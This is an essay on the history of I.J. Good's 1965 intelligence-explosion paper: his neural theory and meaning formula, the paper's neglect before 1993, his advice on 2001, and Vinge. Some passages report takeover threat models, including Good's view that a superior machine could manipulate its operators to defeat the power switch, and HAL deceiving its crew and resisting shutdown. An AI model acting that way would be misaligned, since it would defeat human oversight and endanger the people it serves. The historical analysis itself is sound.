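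The example makes the case for meanings look a little stronger than it is. A brain could save as much by storing one standard sentence for each proposition, as long as it could convert every other wording into the standard one. Good considered this, but thought a language with one standard form for each statement would be extremely hard to design and might even take an ultraintelligent machine. Researchers on machine translation had a similar ambition. Parker Rhodes (1959) wanted to represent the meanings of words so that they could be calculated with, as numbers are in arithmetic. Good hoped to avoid having to design such a language by having the network learn meanings through reinforcement.

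### Meaning as a ratio of probabilities

Good still offered a formula for meaning, which he numbered (7.1). Let *H* be the sequence of assemblies that have just fired in someone's brain, *G* the person's frame of mind, and *S* a statement. (Good used the letter S for both the sequence and the statement.) For any assembly *A*, the formula compares the chance that *A* fires next if a trusted informant says that *S* is true with the chance if the informant says it is false:

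log [ P(*A* | *H*, *G*, *S*) ÷ P(*A* | *H*, *G*, not-*S*) ]

The meaning of *S* is the full set of these values, for every *A*, *H* and *G*.

Suppose *S* is "the last ferry has gone" and *A* is the assembly for "hotel". If *A* has a 20% chance of firing next when the person hears *S* and a 2% chance when the person hears the negation of *S*, the ratio is 10. Its base-10 logarithm is 1, or ten decibans in the codebreakers' units. For the negation of *S*, the value is minus ten decibans. If *A* is equally likely to fire either way, the value is zero, and the statement has no bearing on that thought.

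This is a weight of evidence, the quantity Good had worked with at Bletchley Park. An observer who saw the "hotel" assembly fire would gain ten decibans of evidence that the person had heard *S* rather than its denial. In effect, Good measured a statement's meaning by how strongly the hearer's next thought indicates that they heard it.

He distinguished this from the statement's "effectiveness", which compares the chance of *A* after hearing *S* with the chance before hearing anything. Suppose a person's thoughts occur in proportion to their beliefs. Someone already 95% sure that the ferry has gone has a 19.1% chance of thinking of a hotel before hearing *S*, so hearing it adds only about 0.2 decibans. For someone who is 5% sure, the chance starts at 2.9% and hearing *S* adds about 8.4 decibans. Formula (7.1) gives ten decibans for both people, because what a statement means should not depend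 on whether the hearer already believes it.

Nobody could measure these probabilities in a brain, and the formula counts every stray association as part of the meaning. Good suggested that considering only "literal-minded" men and robots would get closer to the literal meaning. He also thought a measure of causal tendency might work better than the formula.

### Comparison with present neural networks

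Good's guesses about the whole machine have held up much better than his guesses about how it would work inside.

| Good's expectation | Large language models in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| A very large artificial neural network | Right, though it runs as software on general-purpose parallel chips |
| Microscopic radio links between neurons | Wrong |
| Great skill in ordinary language | Right |
| The network learns meanings without anyone first solving semantics | Right |
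| A computer and an information-retrieval system at its command | Right, as models run code and search the web |
| Teaching by reinforcement, as with a child | Partly right, as reinforcement usually follows training on huge amounts of text |
| Ape-level intelligence is most of the struggle | Apparently wrong, as fluent language came before an ape's physical skill |
| Short-term memory fades, and spans about 20 concepts | Wrong, as models can refer back to hundreds of thousands of words |
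| Synapses change in small random steps | Wrong |

The most important thing Good got wrong was the learning rule. Under his rule, a synapse becomes stronger when it helps a neuron to fire, whether or not the network's answer was right. He didn't explain how a reward for a right answer would reach the synapses responsible for it. When developers train a language model, they compare its prediction of the next word with the actual word. They calculate how a small change in each connection would affect the error, then adjust all the connections accordingly. This method is called backpropagation. Even a simple image classifier needs correct answers to compare with. In Antikythera's *Learning*, the makers of a banana detector label each training picture as a banana or something else.

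Some of Good's ideas about representing information look better. Interpretability researchers have found that networks spread a concept over many neurons and reuse each neuron for many concepts, as Good expected of the brain. A language model also does something like his probabilistic regeneration. It works with graded values internally, gives a probability to every possible next word, and only then picks one. These probabilities make a version of formula (7.1) easy to calculate. An experimenter can add a statement to the model's input, then replace it with its denial, and take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of a particular next word. The calculation has the same form as Good's, though it uses words instead of thoughts.

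The section on information retrieval also closely resembles later work. Good described a table of how often each index term occurs in each document. He suggested using it to calculate a vector, or list of numbers, for each term and document, and measuring relevance by the correlation between two vectors. He thought this would take a very large amount of calculation. Latent semantic analysis, a search method from around 1990, uses closely related mathematics, and today's language models also represent words as vectors.

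Little of this seems to come from Good. Present training methods grew out of the perceptron and similar machines, and out of work on backpropagation that became widely known in 1986. Hebb's influence is easier to see, and Brown (2020) says his book still stimulates research on computer models of the brain, robotics and AI. Researchers also still study cell assemblies. According to Middlesex University's *Cell Assemblies*, a page of informal notes, the evidence for them is solid but not conclusive, and scientists still lack a great model. There is no clear sign that Good's subassemblies shaped any of this work. He and the later researchers drew on Hebb and Rosenblatt, which may explain much of the resemblance.

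Good did influence language technology through a paper he published in 1953. It dealt with a problem he stressed in 1965, the difficulty of estimating the probability of something that has never happened. A vocabulary of 30,000 words, for example, has about 450 million possible pairs, and any sample of text will miss most of them. Good's method, which began with an idea of Turing's, estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new by dividing the number of things seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Speech-recognition and translation programs used Good–Turing estimates for years before neural networks took over.

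### Whether the explosion argument needs the theory

The explosion argument does not need the subassembly theory, because it applies to any machine that designs machines better than people do, whatever it is made of. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, sets out the argument without Good's neural theory, and partial reprints of Good's paper, including one of three pages, left out most of the theory. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he would not guess on what principles. He hoped the theory would be useful to psychology even if the first machine was not a neural network. In the argument, the theory mainly supports the assumption that somebody could build the first machine at a price somebody would pay.

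One remark in the rest of the paper bears on the returns to self-improvement. Good guessed that a well-designed machine with 10⁹ components might be as good as a carelessly designed one with 10¹³. (The transcription prints these as 109 and 1013.) If so, good design can be worth a ten-thousandfold increase in hardware, and a machine that was good at design could gain that much without anyone building a bigger computer. This is a better reason to expect steep returns than his guess about doubling the cost, but he did not connect it with the intelligence explosion. It is also only a guess, and designers could get most of that gain only once.

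The kind of machine Good expected matters more for the docility proviso. In his network, overlapping groups of neurons would hold everything the machine had learned, and reinforcement would form these groups without anyone planning the details. He saw this as an advantage, because the builders would not have to solve semantics first. But they would also have no written list of the machine's aims to inspect, so they would have to judge its docility largely from its behavior.

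## Why the paper was little noticed before 1993

Histories of AI risk tend to jump from Good's 1965 paper to an essay that Vinge published in 1993. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, write that the idea of a singularity gained traction only with that essay, which drew heavily on Good. This skips over some earlier attention to the paper. Several leading AI researchers came across it in the 1970s, and at least one popular author used its vocabulary, but they did very little with its argument for an intelligence explosion.

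### Who used it, and for what

The best evidence of how little the paper was noticed before 1993 comes from people who have gone through the early literature by hand. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, lists 312 works that cite the paper, but it does not break that total down by date. It also counts a citation only if a publisher has supplied the citing work's references, which publishers have done inconsistently for old books and conference volumes.

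One unmistakable borrowing from the 1970s has been found, in "The Ignorance Explosion" (1974) by Julius Lukasiewicz, an engineering professor in Ottawa. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, Lukasiewicz repeated the phrase "the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine" from Good's opening sentence, but softened the claim that human survival "depends" on it to "may depend". He added that the machine might instead take over and make the human race "redundant", which is also Good's word. He thought it unlikely that a merely intelligent person could predict what such a device would do, though he found the temptation to speculate irresistible. He gave the danger more prominence than Good had, but the passage doesn't mention machines designing better machines.

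Christopher Evans, a British psychologist and computer scientist, reached far more people with *The Mighty Micro* (1979), a book and television series about microcomputers; the book's American edition was called *The Micro Millennium*. Most of his predictions were nearer-term, such as collision-proof cars, robotic lawn mowers and a wristwatch that monitors the heart, but he thought there would eventually be "ultra-intelligent machines" with powers far greater than people's. The term is unusual enough that Evans very probably got it from Good, directly or indirectly. *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools*, a review in Reason, began with Evans's comparison between the steam engine, which amplified muscle power, and the microprocessor, which would amplify brain power. A reader who remembered only that comparison would have thought of computers as aids to human thinking, whereas Good expected them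 to far surpass it.

The best evidence that people inside AI knew the paper comes from archives. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed a meeting of June 1972, when ten men spent five days at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como discussing the social implications of machine intelligence. All but one, a Scottish banker, came from computing, and they included John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, had spent almost two years arranging the meeting with the Rockefeller Foundation, and he included Good's paper among its texts. Good and Michie had been close friends at Bletchley Park. Powell suspects that their friendship mattered more than the paper's subject, since only a little of the paper deals with social questions.

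The group did discuss danger. Its outline of topics included people losing control because they could not understand complex systems, computers helping "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. Michie also gave the participants a questionnaire that covered, among other things, the risk of an eventual takeover by machines.

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature*, reported a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists that included a question about the risk of machines taking over. About half of those who answered that question called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Fear of a takeover was therefore quite respectable among AI researchers seven years after Good's paper, but the article's 42 references do not include Good.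 Michie warned that city dwellers would come to depend on automated networks for electricity, police and banking that nobody fully understood. He did not describe runaway growth in intelligence, and the remedies he proposed were audits of computer programs and research on programs that could understand other programs.

Michie also does not appear to have passed Good's paper on to students, judging by the surviving plans. When he proposed an Edinburgh course on the philosophy and social implications of machine intelligence, some time between 1973 and 1984, the only preliminary reading he recommended was a survey of expert forecasts from a 1973 AI conference.

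### Good tries again

In 1970 Good returned to the subject in a 13-page article on the social effects of computers. It appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, where few statisticians or AI researchers would have looked. The article discussed the ultraintelligent machine alongside a history of computers, a long list of future uses for them, and a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised cooperation between countries.

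Good's argument for acting early resembles his megakeynes calculation. Even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its effects would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". He proposed an association to consider it, and said his main reason for raising the matter was the hope that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and the safeguards. Two years later, at Villa Serbelloni, McCarthy disagreed, holding that it was "too early to speculate".

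Good also considered control of the power switch as a safeguard, but concluded that it would not be enough. A machine much cleverer than the people around it could influence who its operators were and what they wanted, and could turn public opinion against anyone who objected. People would therefore have to watch the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians. This position is more careful than his 1965 proviso that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. In 1970 Good allowed for a machine that appears helpful while acting against its makers, and he again emphasized its aims, as he had in 1959, though he still did not say how anyone could inspect them.

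He then asked how bad a takeover would be. If machines without consciousness replaced people, their society might be complex, but it would be pointless because nobody would take an interest in it. Good scored such a "zombie world" at zero. He thought that many human societies, with most people in misery and a few in luxury, had scored below zero, so he considered the zombie world preferable to them. The comparison depends on leaving out whatever good the human future might have held, so it will do little to reassure readers who expect that future to go well.

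Good's 1970 article is the second substantial treatment of the subject, after the 1965 paper. People noticed it briefly because Good had let slip some details of his secret wartime work in it, but the rest drew almost no response. Muehlhauser remarked in 2012 that his own paper from that year, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", would be the first to cite the 1970 article for what it says about machine superintelligence. That is a strong claim about a 42-year gap, and one overlooked citation of that kind would refute it, but he had research assistants searching this literature at the time. The association Good had asked for, with a 1980 deadline, certainly never came about in his lifetime in the form he wanted.

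In 1982 Good turned to ethics. He imagined giving a machine many examples of ethical discussion and of behaviour that people called ethical, and having it work out consistent general theories, detailed enough for it to deduce the likely consequences in most realistic situations. Because philosophers had not settled the underlying problems in 2,500 years, he also raised the possibility of building an ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve them.

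He said only that this approach "cannot be ruled out". It has the same weakness as the docility proviso, but the weakness is more serious here because people have no agreed standard of right to check the answer against. The plan also does not specify what would keep the machine's conduct acceptable between its completion and its answer. Good's own 1970 warning is another argument against the approach.

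### Why so few readers took it up

The paper was little noticed partly because of its form. A psychologist would have read it for the theory of memory, and a programmer might not have read it at all. But people who wanted to know what Good thought about intelligent machines could find out elsewhere. In "Logic of Man and Machine", a popular article published in *New Scientist* in 1965, Good argued against the common view that a machine could not match or exceed human intelligence (Toon, 2016, *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*). His 1962 anthology was another outlet.

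Good's reputation as a statistician probably did him some harm too. He had no AI laboratory and no students writing programs, and official secrecy made this worse by hiding his wartime work. Michie, the leading AI researcher who did know of that work, showed the paper to his colleagues, which suggests that knowing about it helped, although friendship explains this equally well. Secrecy can account for the neglect only until the mid-1970s, when the British government began to release the Bletchley story. Good then became more famous as a codebreaker, but the explosion argument was still ignored for nearly twenty years.

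The change of direction in AI research looks at first like a better explanation. By about 1970 most of the field had turned from neural networks to programs that reason with explicit symbols and rules. The systems in Michie's survey play checkers by looking ahead, answer questions about Moon rocks, and plan how a robot should push boxes between rooms. To researchers of this kind, "explosion" already meant the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities to search as a problem gets bigger. Michie called it the natural enemy of the AI worker. In one of his examples, a program that identifies chemicals from measurements faced 14,715,813 possible structures for one compound. Chemical knowledge and one kind of measurement reduced these to 1,284,792, and a second kind of measurement reduced them to one.

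Someone who spent the day fighting that sort of explosion had little use for a theory of overlapping groups of neurons. This explains well why the subassembly theory was neglected, but not why the intelligence explosion argument was, since that argument does not depend on the theory. Neural networks came back into fashion after 1986. If the paper had been overlooked because they were out of fashion, it should have drawn more attention in the late 1980s, but it seems not to have.

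Powell's account of the Villa Serbelloni meeting fits the facts better. The participants were willing to list risks and forecast dates, but they put off acting until machines had improved. They signed a cautious joint conclusion that committed nobody to further work. McCarthy expected AI to help people understand the consequences of their policies, so waiting made sense to him. Michie had more practical worries. When he planned the meeting in 1971, he wanted to discuss "possible threats to man", and his title referred to the social responsibility of the machine intelligence worker. By the time it met, he knew that an official report by the mathematician James Lighthill would soon shift British funding away from his research. The word "responsibility" had been dropped from the title, and benefits now had about as much space as risks. Powell calls it disingenuous to claim that 1972 was too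 early, since the same people were happy to speculate when the speculation was favourable.

The participants had a reasonable case. Machines in 1972 were nowhere near designing other machines, and it is hard to name a safety measure from that year that would have been useful later. Good would have answered that early discussion takes little effort. Michie seems to have come to a similar view. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, then tried in 1974, 1975 and 1976 to hold another meeting on the Greek island of Spetses, but each time he could not find enough money or enough participants. Michie was a well-connected insider and still could not get his colleagues to meet again, so Good, a statistician in Virginia, had little chance of founding an association by writing in an environmental journal.

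The argument also gave AI researchers no experiment or program to work on, and its conclusion was awkward to put in a grant application. This is a guess about motives, but it would explain why those who had the paper only used its vocabulary or put it on a reading list.

### The same idea without Good

Meanwhile, similar ideas kept appearing in print. Von Neumann's lectures on automata were published the year after Good's paper, but he gave them in 1949, so they cannot owe anything to it. Science fiction had described the full loop of machine self-improvement even earlier. In John W. Campbell's story "The Machine" (1935), the inhabitants of another planet build thinking machines and set one the task of making a better one. Campbell wrote, "As it improved itself, it advanced more and more rapidly," describing the accelerating returns that Good's paragraph takes for granted. Writers who came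 to the idea after 1965 could therefore have found it in a magazine rather than in Good's paper.

A citation shows that a writer borrowed from Good, but the lack of one proves little, since people forget where they met an idea. Shared wording helps if the words are unusual. "Ultraintelligent" is unusual enough to show that Lukasiewicz, and probably Evans, borrowed from Good, but "explosion" was an ordinary word in the decades after Hiroshima. Shared omissions can be better evidence than shared words. Good did not say how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, so a writer who follows his steps and leaves out the same things has probably read him. A writer who reaches the same conclusion by a different argument probably has not.

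By that test Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, looks independent. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the theory of machine learning, imagined a machine about as good as a human scientist, especially a computer scientist. Copies of it would be cheap, because the makers could transfer what one machine had learned straight into the next. He let *c* stand for the size of the whole computer science community, people and machines together, with today's human community as 1. Let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and *R* the yearly spending on machines. He then wrote two equations:

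d*c*/d*t* = *R x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A c*

The first equation turns money into artificial scientists, more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the price of computing falls at a speed proportional to the number of scientists working on it. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, so that a community of size 1 doubles computing power per dollar every four years, about the pace he saw around him. When the community doubles, the doubling time shrinks to two years. Put together, the equations give

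d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Because of the squared term, *c* grows faster than exponentially and reaches infinity at a definite date. Solomonoff supposed that 10,000 machines would match the human community and would one day cost $100 million in total. Spending another $10 million a year makes *R* equal to 0.1, and *c* then reaches infinity after about 11 years. At $100 million a year, it takes between four and five years.

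Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He noted that such results usually mean the equations have stopped applying, and that expecting the price of computing to keep falling meant trusting in technologies nobody had discovered yet. He still thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. The weak point is his second equation, which assumes that twice as many scientists always make progress twice as fast, however much they have already discovered. But he stated the assumption, where Good had not. He also needed only a great many machines about as clever as humans, not one cleverer than any human. In an afterword he argued that one big machine would do better than the same capacity split among separate minds, because its parts could share ideas in full detail. He never mentioned Good, but he did mention two failures that made self-improving machines look remote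 in 1985. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver program to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which had done well on several other problems, could not find good rules for improving itself.

It is less clear whether Good influenced Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT. In a 1984 afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*, Minsky warned that the ultimate risk would come when people designed programs to make themselves ever more powerful, since a slight accident of careless design might lead the programs to put their goals ahead of ours. He had at least heard of Good, as both had advised Kubrick on *2001*. But his examples came from fiction, including that film's computer HAL and a robot story from 1947. He also attributed the danger to people's inability to state what they want, an idea that is not in Good's 1965 paper.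 If Good influenced him, it was probably through conversation or the film.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, came very near Good's first sentence, about the survival of man. He conceded that intelligent machines threatened human existence but argued for building them anyway, because a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would arrive sooner or later, and a bigger and more competent culture would have a better chance of surviving it. Good had not given these reasons, and the danger Moravec described came from competition with machines only as clever as people. Moravec also argued that human-level machines were coming by comparing the growth of computing with the pace of evolution, which Good had not done. In 1987 the mathematician Jack Schwartz, a critic of AI, had written that the first real success in the field could lead swiftly to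 superintelligence, so the idea was available even to people who doubted that AI would work.

Probably none of these writers copied Good's paragraph. Commenting as lukeprog under his 2012 timeline, Muehlhauser said he compiled it partly because the history helps show how often people reach such conclusions independently. He had also thought there was a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old texts that he had not met elsewhere, but he reported finding none. Those texts include the 1970 article, which warns about the power switch. If Muehlhauser was right that nobody had cited the article for this warning, later writers had worked out the same point for themselves.

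## Good's part in 2001: A Space Odyssey

*2001: A Space Odyssey* is a 1968 film by the American director Stanley Kubrick and a novel by the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, published the same year. They developed the story together. Scientists find an alien object on the Moon, and a spacecraft leaves for Jupiter (Saturn in the novel) to investigate. A talking computer, HAL 9000, runs the ship. HAL makes a mistake, discovers that the two astronauts on duty plan to disconnect it, and kills everyone on board except one, who shuts it down.

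Good advised Kubrick on computers and gave a filmed interview that Kubrick meant to show before the story began. Neither Good's name nor his argument appeared on screen, but Clarke used both in print.

### The advice on computers

On 22 September 1965, Kubrick sent a memo to Roger Caras, vice-president of his production company, saying he wanted a "mad computer expert" who could help with dialogue and jargon and who thought about the future of computers. He asked whether IBM could lend him someone from England. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'* reproduces the memo.

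Good was a fellow at Oxford with a post at the nearby Atlas Computer Laboratory, and he had just written two pieces about intelligent machines. The Guardian's obituary says he "must have seemed the obvious man" because of those publications, but this is a guess. He may also have come to the film through IBM, for which he had evaluated the perceptron. He told Banks that IBM later offered him a job, which he turned down after much thought.

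Little record of Good's advice seems to survive, but Minsky, who also advised Kubrick, described his own conversations with the director. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, recorded in 2011, he recalled that Kubrick first came to him to ask about computer graphics and later invited him to the studios. Kubrick told him nothing exact about the story but wanted to get the background right. Minsky mainly remembered being asked whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. He answered that their voices would be very good but that he doubted they would understand much of what they said.

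MGM's publicity document *Background Information on "2001"* (1968) claims that leading experts in the United States and England had assured Kubrick that computers would talk by 2001. Good may have been one of the English experts, but MGM did not name them. The publicists used Turing's test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's, to explain how a machine could think.

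If Kubrick asked Good the same sort of question, the intelligence explosion might not have come up. A director designing a spaceship for a film set in 2001 needs to know what its computer would be like, and Good's argument is about the computers that would come after it.

### Where and when he gave it

Accounts differ on when Good advised Kubrick. According to *In Memoriam*, Virginia Tech's 2009 obituary, Good went to Hollywood briefly in 1967 to advise him. The Telegraph's *Professor Jack Good* describes the work as one of his first assignments in America, which would put it after he reached Blacksburg in July 1967. A post on the Virginia Tech library's blog puts it before he moved.

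The best evidence is a photograph, printed with the Banks interview, of Good with Frederick Ordway, the film's scientific consultant. According to the caption, they were at Borehamwood Studios, north of London, while the film was in production. Kubrick had his office at MGM's British studios and made the film there. Good lived in Oxford, about 50 miles away, so he had no reason to meet Kubrick in California.

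The blog post is probably right. The caption gives no date, and Good could have flown back to see Kubrick, who was still working on the film in England after July 1967, but it is much simpler to suppose that he visited from Oxford between Kubrick's memo and his own departure. The two obituaries appeared more than forty years after the event and give no source for their versions. Their writers may have combined two facts they knew, that Good moved to America in 1967 and that he worked on a famous film.

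Few people who saw the film could have known that Good had any part in it. The 1968 credits named only about 27 of the crew. Anthony Frewin, who had been Kubrick's assistant on the film, printed a far longer list that was originally compiled for a showing in London (Frewin, 2001, *2OO1*). It includes a leopard trainer and a minicab firm but not Good. Minsky is missing too, so the omission is weak evidence of how much Kubrick valued either man's advice.

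### The interview

Kubrick originally planned to open the film with about ten minutes of experts discussing life on other worlds. He worried that audiences would otherwise expect a film about bug-eyed monsters (Barnes, 2005, *2001 The Secrets of Kubrick's Classic*). Caras wrote to scientists, philosophers and theologians in 1966 (Film Stories, *2001*), and Kubrick sent him round the world with a 35mm camera (Hunt, 2006, *Are We Alone?*). Caras recorded 21 interviews, including ones with the writer Isaac Asimov, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the physicist Freeman Dyson.

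Kubrick then dropped the prologue. Frewin told Barnes that the film kept getting longer until there was no time for it. Kubrick's own explanation was that he decided after the first screening for MGM executives that opening with a prologue was not a good idea, and cut it immediately. His account appears in *The Making of Kubrick's 2001*, a 1970 paperback edited by Jerome Agel and partly reproduced on the website Scraps from the Loft. If Kubrick's account is right, Good's interview stayed in the plan until the film was nearly finished.

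The prologue would not have spread the argument far in any case. Ten minutes divided among 21 people is less than half a minute each, and Good's 89-word paragraph on the intelligence explosion takes longer than that to read aloud.

Frewin later searched for the footage, hoping to include it on a DVD, but could not find it. He thought it probably survived in a mislabelled can in some laboratory, since Kubrick never threw anything away and still had chequebook stubs from the 1940s. He did find transcripts that Kubrick's secretary had prepared to help with the editing, and he published them in 2005 as *Are We Alone?*. Poole (2018) notes in *The Myth of Progress* that the Kubrick Archive in London holds the originals.

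According to Barnes, Good suggested in the interview that telepathic communication might be the next stage in human evolution and that computers might have personality traits. Good was 88 when the transcripts came out, and he stood by what he had said. He told Barnes that his Windows 98 computer told lies and often forced him to shut it down improperly, and that people would call a human who behaved like that neurotic.

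A machine can have a personality without being able to design a better machine, so neither idea is the explosion argument. Barnes wrote that some interviewees had discussed "ultra-intelligent" computers, which is Good's word, but he did not say which of them used it. Frewin's book is the place to check whether Good described the explosion on film for Caras.

Good may have talked about personality because the interviewer asked him to, since the subject recurs in the eleven other interviews that Agel printed. Frederick Durant of the National Air and Space Museum thought that machines with emotions might develop neuroses and need rest. Gerald Feinberg, a physicist at Columbia University, imagined one computer acting as psychiatrist to another. Kubrick had a reason to ask, because in August 1966 he was worried about whether IBM knew that his story featured a "psychotic computer".

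Feinberg also said he hoped that the superintelligent machine "isn't literally mankind's last invention". This is so close to Good's line about the last invention that Feinberg must have been answering it, though Good's name does not appear. He could have read the paper, or Caras could have asked him about the line. Agel's edited text leaves out most of the questions, so it doesn't show which.

Feinberg mentioned the fear that such machines might decide people were unnecessary, and rejected it. He argued that even a superintelligent machine would have only the motives people gave it, so if the machines began "improving themselves or inventing new things", the results would be as much human inventions as theirs. This overlooks the possibility that people might give a machine motives they didn't intend. Still, in 1970 a paperback about a popular film contained the last-invention line, the idea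 of machine self-improvement and an attempted rebuttal, in a passage that doesn't mention Good.

### What Clarke wrote

Clarke named Good in the novel's account of how engineers built HAL, which the IEEE Computer Society quotes. In the story, Minsky and Good worked out in the 1980s how neural networks could be "generated automatically", by a kind of self-replication, to suit any learning program the designers chose. Engineers could then grow artificial brains much as a human brain develops.

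Clarke's sentence credits two real people with a discovery they had not made, in a decade that was still in the future when he wrote. The Telegraph is wrong that it quotes Good's 1965 paper and that it explains how HAL acquired a mind of its own. The nearest thing in the paper is Good's hope that a network could learn from reinforcement without its builders planning the details, but he did not propose networks that replicate themselves. The passage also doesn't explain why HAL turns on the crew. Clarke explains that later in the novel, where HAL breaks down because its orders to hide the purpose of the mission conflict with its being built to tell the truth.

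Clarke's choice of Minsky looks odd in hindsight. Minsky had built a small neural network machine in the early 1950s, but in 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book that became famous for showing what simple networks cannot do. Clarke's date, the 1980s, was closer to Good's expectations and fell mostly inside the range Good had given IBM for a really useful artificial brain, though Good later wished Clarke had written "1990s".

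The same passage of the novel describes progress quite differently from Good. Clarke made HAL the product of the third great breakthrough in computing, after those of the 1940s and the 1960s, and remarked that these seemed to come every twenty years. People in the story already worry that the next is due. In an intelligence explosion, each breakthrough should come sooner than the last or be bigger, but Clarke's come at regular intervals. People make them, and no machine in the passage designs its successor.

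Clarke knew the real argument, however, and presented it to a large audience in "The Mind of the Machine", an essay in *Playboy* in December 1968, a few months after the film opened. He wrote that once machines became intelligent, they would rapidly improve themselves in a kind of chain reaction. Each generation might last only months, and the merely intelligent machine would soon give way to the ultraintelligent one. He discussed Good by name and repeated his remark that building such a machine would be playing with fire, and that fire had once helped people keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied that people might now turn out to be the other animals.

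The essay describes Good's loop, uses his word "ultraintelligent" and names him, so Clarke clearly borrowed from him. Clarke also gave an idea of how long a generation would take, which Good's paragraph did not. He had already argued in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) that machines would eventually succeed people, so he mainly took the mechanism from Good. He reprinted the essay in a 1972 collection, *Report on Planet Three*.

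MGM's publicity conveyed little of this. In it, Clarke forecast that computers would take over office work and that the unemployed would receive money so they could keep buying things. He ended by suggesting, with a smile, that governments might have to tax computers heavily.

### What HAL's story leaves out

HAL does not design a better computer or improve itself. According to MGM, it can reproduce most activities of the human brain with far greater speed and reliability. That falls short of ultraintelligence. The danger ends when the surviving astronaut removes HAL's memory units.

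The story has more to do with Good's proviso that the machine be docile. HAL, which Poole calls deceitful, hides what it knows from the crew and then tries to stop them from switching it off. Good's 1970 warning about the power switch was more pessimistic than the film, because he thought a much cleverer machine could win over the people in charge of it. HAL kills crew members instead, and Bowman still manages to switch it off.

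HAL brought at least one person into the field. Museum of the Moving Image's *The Spark* profiles Anders Sandberg, who studied threats to human survival at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom founded. Sandberg saw the film on television as a teenager in Sweden and credited it with shaping his later work. He admired Kubrick for making the computer a protagonist and not just a clanking robot, so his debt is to Kubrick's storytelling. Readers of Clarke's *Playboy* essay, however, could have learned the whole explosion argument without opening *Advances in Computers*. A later writer's use of "ultraintelligent" may therefore come from Clarke, and a mention of HAL doesn't show that the writer knew of Good's work.

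## What Vinge took from Good, 1983 to 1993

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He gave the idea of runaway machine intelligence its lasting name, the Singularity. He seems to have reached most of the idea through science fiction, and to have looked up Good about ten years after first publishing it. In 1993 he quoted Good's paragraph in an essay that probably found many more readers than *Advances in Computers* had.

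### From "Bookworm, Run!" to *Omni*

In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* printed "Bookworm, Run!", the first story Vinge sold in the United States. Its hero is a chimpanzee whose intelligence experimenters have raised to the human level. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge said the ending already touched on how radically things might change as a result. *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, had described accelerating self-improvement in his own 1935 story "The Machine". Vinge later recalled proposing a sequel about a human with an amplified mind, and Campbell replying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

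Vinge faced this problem throughout his career. He liked grand stories about interstellar empires, but he came to think that people would create minds cleverer than their own long before they could found an empire. A writer who wanted to write about such an empire had to explain why those minds had not appeared.

In 1982 Vinge sat on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. By his own account, he first used the word "singularity" in this sense there. He recalled in 2001 that it had struck him on the panel that things would change very soon after any machine matched human intelligence, because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. He also met Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist, at the conference. According to the 2008 interview in Orban (2024), *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Moravec already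 knew the whole argument and objected only to the word. Moravec told him that someone taking part in the change would find it smooth and intelligible, and added, "I intend to ride that curve." Vinge gave these accounts about twenty years or more after the event, but he told the story consistently.

Vinge used the word "singularity" in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the central passage in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impossible to see into as the inside of a black hole. He thought this already haunted a number of science fiction writers, and that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between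 to keep the world intelligible.

Some reference pages date Vinge's column ten years too late. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* puts it in January 1993 and describes it as being about "the first ultraintelligent machine", which is Good's term. A reader of that page would think Vinge wrote the column a few weeks before the essay in which he quoted Good. The column certainly dates from 1983. Vinge lists it under that year in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", and Danaylov (2012) reproduced a scan of the page it appeared on in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*.

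Vinge's next novels partly work around the problem he had described. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people who have skipped far into the future find the Earth empty and argue about whether the human race died out or turned into something else. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) divides the galaxy into zones, some of which do not permit superhuman minds. Other writers picked up the word "Singularity" from him. In a 1989 *Analog* story by Marc Stiegler, a character credits Vinge with the Singularity and explains it as a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up. By then the explanation no longer included superhuman minds, and it had never mentioned Good.

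### When Vinge learned of Good

The 1983 passage uses neither "ultraintelligent" nor "intelligence explosion", and it doesn't describe machines designing better machines. Vinge went straight from greater intelligence to a future that people cannot understand. Nothing in the wording suggests that he was working from Good's paragraph.

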